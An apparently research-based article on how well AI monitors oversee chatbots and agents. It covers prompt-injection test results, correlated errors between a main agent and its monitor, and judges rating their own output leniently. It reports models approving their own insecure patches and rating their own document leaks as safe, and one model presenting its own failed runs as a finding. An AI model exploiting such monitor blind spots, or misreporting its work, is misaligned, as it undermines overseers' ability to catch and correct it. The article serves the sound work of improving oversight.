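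Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

This result is better evidence of how well the main agents resisted the attacks than of any advantage in hiding command results from the monitor. With no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so a monitor had little to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review succeeded 19.03% of the time, so OpenAI's monitor had far more to stop, and it was associated with a drop of more than two-thirds. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

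## How often two models make the same mistake

Limiting what a monitor reads protects it from planted instructions, but it doesn't help when both models get the same thing wrong on their own. The monitor then raises no objection to the main agent's mistake, and the log looks the same as it would for a correct reply.

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Swedish railways ran two separately developed programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. This catches an error in one program, but not the same error in both. Engineers usually assumed that separate teams would rarely make the same mistake.

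### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

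Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, based on the test statistic in the paper. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too.

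Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. A NASA-led group that used a more elaborate development process, with 20 programs from four universities, also found that failures weren't independent, although critics of the Knight and Leveson experiment had argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults.

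One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every model. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and two unrelated models each get half of the hard inputs wrong and all the easy ones right. Each model then has an error rate of 5%, so if their errors were independent across all inputs, both would err on 0.25% of them. But if chance alone decides which hard inputs each model gets wrong, both err on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs, or ten times as many.

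In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, models from several developers, and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

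The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from most of the tools.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. Average failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group can easily outvote. The remaining failures were mostly shared between programs. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and 68% of groups never failed. The average of 131 is about what one would expect if nearly all the other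 groups failed on the same 419 inputs. A main agent and its monitor are only two programs, so they can't use a majority vote.

### Calculating the shared error rate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that relates two models' shared errors to each model's accuracy. Both models judge whether each claim in a set of false claims is true. E₁ is 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and E₂ is defined the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two models' error rates, p₁ and p₂.

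The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the false claim, so its average is the shared error rate. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = shared error − p₁p₂

The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is √(p(1 − p)), which gives

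shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what the correlation adds.

Suppose the two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the shared error rate rises by the product of the correlation and the two standard deviations, 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218 = 1.96%, to about 2.5%. The shared rate can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model, and it reaches that limit at a correlation of 0.69.

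In a chatbot, the main agent is often a better model than the monitor, because the monitor has to be cheap to run. For example, the main agent might accept 500 of every 10,000 false claims, while the monitor would accept 10% of false claims overall. If the two models' errors were independent, the monitor would object to 450 of the 500 claims that the main agent accepts. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, it would object to only 254 and miss the other 49%.

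If the roles are reversed, with the monitor at a 5% error rate and the main agent at 10%, the monitor exposes 75% of the main agent's errors instead of 95%.

The formula can also compare possible replacements for the monitor. In this table, the main agent always has an error rate of 5%:

| Monitor's error rate | Error correlation | Shared error | Main agent's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
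| 10% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2.7% | 45% |

Lowering the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.3 to 0.2 helps about as much as halving the monitor's error rate. But a monitor whose errors are less correlated with the main agent's does worse than the original if it is also twice as likely to be wrong.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

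To find out how large the correlation is in practice, Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets:

- short factual statements, such as which country a city is in
- answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions
- yes-or-no answers about a passage
- statements that may or may not follow from a text
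- claims about whether a film review is positive

The researchers measured each model's judgments of the claims in two ways. For the direct answer, they asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also trained two kinds of probe on each model's activations to separate true claims from false ones. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the average for true claims and the average for false ones, and a logistic probe uses weights fitted by logistic regression.

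The comparison covered 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. With mass-mean probes, errors were positively correlated in every combination. On average, 9.1% of false claims were accepted by both probes. The less accurate probe in a pair flagged only about 43% of the better probe's errors.

### A monitor from another family

Choosing a monitor from a different model family is the standard advice for avoiding shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes on models from the same family with pairs from different families:

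| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Shared error, same family | Shared error, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The errors were clearly less correlated across families, but shared error hardly changed, and with logistic probes it was slightly higher.

Part of the explanation is the chance makeup of the sample. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without those two families, the correlation for mass-mean probes still fell, from 0.36 to about 0.30. Shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes.

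The gain is so small because only one of the formula's two parts shrank. For mass-mean probes in this fairer comparison, the shared error due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims. The part that would exist even with independent errors stayed at about 5%, because the models were no more accurate. Among pairs of similar size, the researchers could no longer detect a clear drop in correlation, although only 72 combinations were left.

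Shared error varied far more between individual pairs than between the two groups, ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Picking the least correlated pair was a poor strategy. On the short factual statements, 4.9% of the false claims got past both probes in that pair, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. The least correlated pairs tended to contain weaker models, as in the last row of the table of replacements above.

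These figures come from probes, whereas a monitor from another family usually reads text. Some evidence from written programs suggests that mixing models helps more there. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, simulated majority votes among the solutions, and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups of three solutions from different models achieved 43% of that expected gain, while groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

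A different model is better than another copy of the same one, but it provides less than half of the benefit that independent errors would. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91. The size of the benefit will differ for a monitor, because in a vote one model's error can be outvoted even if a second model is no better.

An operator choosing between two equally accurate monitors should prefer the one from a different model family than the main agent's. A monitor from the main agent's own family may well be the better choice if it is noticeably more accurate.

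### Why probes shared fewer errors

Probes made fewer shared errors than the models' direct answers. A fair comparison needs some care, because many of the models tended to say yes, and two models that accept nearly everything will share many errors whatever their differences. Gorbett and colleagues therefore raised or lowered each model's threshold until its direct answers accepted the same share of claims as its probe. The table splits the shared error rate into the two terms of the formula, using mass-mean probes:

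| | Direct answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Shared error | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first row, so it comes from greater accuracy. The correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for direct answers, too small a difference to mean much. With logistic probes, the errors were clearly more correlated than with direct answers.

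The comparison favours the probes in one respect, since the researchers trained them on labelled claims, while the models answered without training for the task. Training both probes of a pair on the same claims could also make their errors more alike. When the researchers trained the two probes on separate claims, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and didn't fall for mass-mean probes.

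Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate monitor than two separate monitors' scores were with each other. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Gorbett and colleagues, because the two studies compared different pairs. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on two different models, while Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separately trained monitor that read the text. Two probes can fail in similar ways even if a probe and a text-reading monitor fail in different ways. The studies also measured different things, since Anthropic's correlation covers all scores on attempts to get forbidden information, while Gorbett and colleagues' covers only errors on false claims.

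Given these results, a designer could reasonably pair a probe with a monitor that reads text, but adding a second probe on another model gives no special protection against shared errors.

### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

To measure how often two models make the same mistake, someone normally has to know which claims are false. An operator rarely knows this for live conversations, and can't infer it from whether the models agree, because both can accept the same false claim.

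Gorbett and colleagues get around part of this problem with pairs of contradictory claims. Each pair contains exactly one true claim, for example:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about at least one of them, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The shared error rate is therefore at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

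Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and in 10 of them both accept the false claim. In six of these, both models also accept the true claim, so the check finds six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The check misses these errors because that model doesn't contradict itself. It therefore reports a minimum of 6% when the real rate is 10%.

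No other calculation from the same answers could raise that minimum. When both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller" for a pair of numbers, their answers are the same whether both models are right or both are wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside knowledge about the numbers.

How many shared errors the check finds depends heavily on how the models fail. With direct answers at their usual threshold, it found 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, in large part because the models tended to say yes. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, it found 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it found 5% to 77%, because this training teaches a probe to give consistent answers, even when they are wrong. Better training can therefore make the check less useful.

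A pharmacy could try the check on its chatbot with pairs of claims such as "an adult may take two of these tablets in one night" and the same sentence with "may not". If the main agent and the monitor often accept both versions, the pharmacy learns that the monitor is unreliable on doses, but it learns very little if they never do. The claims also have to be specific enough that the two versions can't both be true, since otherwise accepting both isn't an error.

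The check gives a rate of shared errors, but it doesn't identify which claims both models got wrong. To find them, the researchers tried ranking the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its threshold. Among the 10% of claims ranked most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted. A reviewer with time to read only those most doubtful claims would find more than twice as many shared errors as by reading the same number at random, though most of the claims would still be true.

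A separate detector, trained to find shared errors from the models' activations, worked well on the kind of claims it had been trained on but much less well on new datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better one alone, so shared errors seem to have no signature that appears only when the two models are compared.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so questions with more options are needed to show whether models tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards that had recorded many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions.

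| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

The random figure for Helm is a third because each question has three wrong options. Most HuggingFace questions have nine.

Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because a good question has a tempting wrong answer, and two models that know something about the subject may both choose it even if they have nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible. The reason for the agreement matters little for monitoring, because the second model misses the error either way.

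Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. They estimated that on Helm, agreement on errors rose by about 14 percentage points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but by only about 2 points if they came from the same company. On HuggingFace, higher accuracy added about 5 points, the same company about 7 and the same underlying architecture about 8. That leaderboard includes many modified versions of the same few models, which may be why a common origin mattered more there.

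Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Greater accuracy can still help monitoring when accurate models agree more often. Better models make fewer errors, so they can share fewer errors in total even if a larger proportion of their errors coincide. But the second model's value grows more slowly than its accuracy suggests. Two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Comparing their answers would not have revealed those errors.

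### Models as judges

Kim and colleagues then tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted an answer as correct if the judge had chosen the same option, instead of checking it against the official answer key.

Judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some especially overrated models from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the correct answer wrong.

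An example with invented numbers shows how a judge can inflate a weaker model's score. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, the weaker model gets 70 right, and both are right on 65. Both are then wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts nine wrong answers because they match its own. It also rejects the weaker model's right answers on the five questions that only the weaker model got right. The judge therefore gives the weaker model a score of 65 + 9 = 74 instead of 70.

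If the two had matched on only a third of their joint errors, the judge would have accepted five wrong answers and rejected five right ones, and the score would have been exactly 70. A monitor's total can therefore be accurate even when it misses some violations and raises false alarms. Someone evaluating a monitor needs to check its individual verdicts against human labels, not just its violation count.

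The judges answered the questions themselves, and software compared the results. The judges never read the other models' answers, so the same-company effect here comes purely from similar mistakes, not favouritism.

### From fixed questions to a conversation

A monitor in a live chatbot usually has a different task from the models in these studies. In the leaderboards, both models answer the same question, whereas in g-AMIE the main agent interviews a patient and the monitor decides whether one reply contains medical advice. The main agent might give advice because the patient pressed for it, even though the same model would recognise the reply as advice if asked directly. Such errors could be much less correlated than errors of knowledge, and a second call to the same model could catch many of them.

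The correlation could also be higher in a conversation because the main agent writes the claims that the monitor has to check, and it may add reasons that make a false claim more convincing. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text written by another, a case they didn't test. Their models also answered without reasoning first, unlike monitors such as Safety Reasoner.

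The questions a user asks aren't a random sample. An attacker can reuse a request that fools both models, and a user in distress may return to the same subject every night for weeks. The average rate of shared mistakes over thousands of unrelated questions is therefore a poor predictor of what either person will experience.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed longer texts, which is a little closer to live monitoring. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The reviewing models had no access to the conversation that had produced them.

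Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the texts found a combined 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a model from another developer raised the figure to 56.7%. The improvement may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing model families, because two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

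The study is small and has one author. He left out one set of reviews because he couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output, and he describes the other same-model records as unverified. The errors were also planted rather than made by the writing model, so the results show how much two reviewers overlap, but not whether a reviewer overlooks the same things that led the writing model into error.

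An operator could test whether its monitor makes the same mistakes as its main agent. People would label two sets of rule-breaking replies, one from the main agent and one from chatbots built on other models, and the operator would compare the monitor's miss rates on the two sets. If the monitor misses 10% of the other chatbots' violations but 30% of the main agent's, shared errors are a likely cause. The main agent's violations might also be harder to spot, so a second monitor from another model family should judge the same two sets. If the second monitor also misses 30% of the main agent's violations, switching to it would not lower that miss rate.

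## Whether a monitor is lenient towards itself and similar models

A monitor may also miss more of its main agent's violations because it judges them leniently. If the monitor and the main agent share an error, the monitor doesn't recognise the fault, whoever wrote the text. A lenient monitor would recognise the same fault in other text, but scores it less severely because of which model wrote the text or how familiar the text looks.

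Suppose the pharmacy chatbot drafts the reply "You've doubled them before without any trouble, so it should be fine tonight," and the software blocks any reply that scores 6 or more out of 10. A monitor that gives this draft a 3 regardless of its author has misjudged it. A monitor is lenient if it gives the draft an 8 when it comes from a stranger but a 4 when it comes from the main agent. Both monitors let the chatbot's reply through, but to fix the lenient one, the operator may only need to change how the software presents the text.

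### Models that prefer their own summaries

The problem came up when researchers began using language models to grade other models' output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), using summaries of 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each article had four summaries, written by a person, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The judging model compared its own summary with one from another source, both unlabeled, and chose the better one.

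The researchers ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and averaged the results, because Llama 2 changed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%.

All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by humans. There were no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but the models' preferences can be checked against each other. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 judges by the same standard, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries a 30% chance. For each pair of models, the chances they gave their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so differences in quality, judged by a common standard, can't explain all of the preference.

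However, the models may have different standards. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may consider a certain style good and then write in it. The model would then prefer its own text for its style, and would also favour text by others in the same style.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries partly because they recognise them. When asked which summary was its own, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Further training on 500 articles brought GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the retrained models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. In one collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary wrongly labelled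 as theirs, but in the other, swapping made no clear difference.

A monitor usually scores one text at a time instead of choosing between two. When rating single summaries from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed signs of favoring their own, but Llama 2 rated summaries from all sources similarly.

### The same action in a different part of the conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closer to monitoring. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared, which rules out differences in quality or style. They compared three formats:

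| Format | Where the model encounters the action |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | In a new conversation, as text supplied by the user |
| Previous turn | In its own earlier reply, which the user then asks it to rate |
| Same turn | In the reply it is writing, which ends with the rating |

The tests covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to fix a bug) and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. In another, comments planted in the code led the model to write an insecure patch, and the model then rated the patch's risk or decided whether to approve it. Other tasks involved scam emails and an assistant that could leak confidential documents.

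For the first task, Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1 in 100 pairs wrongly in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated a patch in the same reply.

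The format raised GPT-5's scores more for faulty patches than for working ones, so no threshold would restore the original separation. If it had raised every score by one point, an operator could have compensated by making the threshold one point stricter.

In one test with insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the format implied that the patch was its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

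Stating who wrote the patch made little difference. In a fresh context, a model's average scores typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. The model was more lenient when the patch was in its own part of the conversation, and most lenient when it had actually written the patch.

This makes the problem easy to overlook if a developer tests the monitor by placing patches from various sources in its earlier replies and measuring how well it rates them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both of the formats where GPT-5 had done worse on them. With essays that the models hadn't written, the average shift was towards leniency for three of the ten models and towards harshness for the other seven. A developer would need to test the monitor on output it has just produced.

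A fresh context removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but they defined that leniency as the difference from a fresh context, so their comparison can't show that a monitor with a fresh context is neutral. The AUROC of 0.99 leaves little room for leniency in the patch task. However, Panickssery and colleagues found self-preference in models that read the summaries in new prompts, and a model may still find its own style familiar in a fresh context.

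The experiments used short exchanges, so the effect could be larger or smaller after hours of work by an agent.

### How similar two models are

Even a monitor that is a different model from the chatbot might be lenient if the two models are alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate, since two very good models agree on most questions just by being right.

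Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses multiple-choice questions. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

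similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first term of the chance agreement covers correct answers, and the second covers wrong ones, assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and each assigns the correct option a probability of 70% on average. Their chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, their similarity is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. If each model instead assigns the correct option 80% on average, chance agreement is 0.653, and the same observed agreement gives a similarity of about −0.04.

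Using probabilities also prevents small differences from counting as full disagreement. If one model gives the first of two answers a probability of 51% and the other gives it 49%, they almost agree, although their first choices differ.

Like the leaderboard study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, CAPA treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, which can make two models look more alike than they are.

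### Do judges favour similar models?

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing an option and once by writing an answer. They calculated the models' similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%).

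Some of that correlation could come from accuracy, since weak models tend to be less similar to strong judges and also deserve lower marks. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy left unexplained. The correlation remained significant for all nine judges and was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the largest.

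Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer applicants like themselves. But shared errors could produce the same result without any leniency. A judge with no answer key must rely on its own knowledge, and CAPA is high when two models choose the same wrong answers. If both models place a river in the same wrong country, the judge will accept that answer from any model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found inflated marks even when the judges never read the other models' answers.

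One way to separate the two explanations would be to look only at questions the judge answers correctly. If the judge still accepted more wrong answers from similar models than from dissimilar ones, leniency would be a more likely cause. Goel and colleagues claim only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

The problem may grow as models improve. The researchers divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. CAPA corrects for accuracy, so this isn't just because better models are right more often. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so they don't explain much of the trend either.

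Similarity between models can also matter when one labels the other's training data, as happens with some trained monitors. In 12 pairs of small models, the model trained on the labels gained more from them the more it differed from the model that supplied them.

### Whether the preferred output is simply better

A judge may be right to prefer its own answers, because a strong model writes better answers than a weak one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified from harmful self-preference by checking whether the preferred answer is objectively better. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly when the judge's own answer was poor. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more than weaker models did.

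Even the harmful part need not be leniency. A judge that has worked out a wrong answer will probably prefer that answer from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats wrong answers from other models. These are the results for maths problems on which the judges reasoned before deciding:

| Judge | Harmful self-preference before correction | After correction |
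|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | −7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.9% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 46.6% | 8.3% |

More than half of the apparent bias disappeared for every judge. The remaining bias was statistically significant for all three Qwen models but for neither Llama model. The judges' inability to recognise wrong answers explains most of the effect here, but some models also seem to favour their own mistakes.

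It isn't clear that newer models favor themselves less. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Poor judgement can also look like self-preference, and recent models still show poor judgement in open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing charts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

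*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer that makes this mistake would probably accept it in anyone's report. If it preferred its own report to a better one by a person, it might be repeating the mistake rather than favoring its own work. Having it also compare the person's report with another model's would help show whether authorship mattered.

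The patch experiments by Khullar and colleagues are the best evidence that leniency is a separate effect from quality and shared error. The same model rated the same patch differently, so neither the patch nor the model's knowledge can explain the change.

### What reduces leniency

Running the monitor in **a fresh context** has the strongest support and is simple to set up. The software copies the conversation and the proposed action into a new prompt, so the monitor reads them as someone else's text. This takes more computation than staying in the same conversation, as LaMDA's safety ratings and Anthropic's self-assessments do. The self-assessments mainly concern the user's request, so leniency towards the model's own actions may affect them less. A monitor that rewrites replies, like the one in g-AMIE, may be lenient towards its own rewrites, so each check of a rewrite should also start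 in a new context.

**Hiding authorship** works less reliably. Removing a label does little if the label had little effect, and a model may recognise its own style anyway. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) altered answers before a judge compared them. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but removing the differences in style more thoroughly brought it back. They suggest that models can recognise and prefer their own answers at many levels of meaning. Once the style is gone, the judge may also prefer the answer it agrees with. Rewording carries a further risk for a monitor, because changing "you could take two" to "you should take two" might turn an acceptable reply into a violation, or the reverse.

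**Using a different model** as the monitor avoids the leniency a model shows when rating its own actions. In the coding tests, that leniency was mostly found when the author and the rater were the same model. A different model may still make similar mistakes to the main agent, since Goel and colleagues found such similarities across developers. An operator could measure how similar several candidates are to the main agent, but should compare their accuracy first, because a dissimilar monitor may just be less accurate.

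**A specific rubric** helps most when its criteria are easy to verify. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed criteria for grading each reply. Even with these criteria, Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models, and the smallest overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which depend less on the judge's opinion. A criterion such as "the reply states a dose" should therefore be safer than one such as "the reply is appropriate". The generic judge in PAIR-SAFE had a similarly vague standard and sent back only 0.39% of replies, but this could be because it was instructed to overlook minor flaws rather than because it was lenient towards the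 main agent.

**Reasoning before the verdict** reduced harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more had no consistent effect on its leniency towards its own insecure code. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without changing how it treats an action it has already taken.

An operator can check for leniency without knowing which replies broke a rule. The operator can have the monitor score a sample of the chatbot's latest replies twice, once in the usual format and once in a fresh context. If the scores are consistently milder in the usual format, the format is causing leniency. An error that the monitor shares with the chatbot would produce the same score both times, so people still need to label the replies to find such errors.
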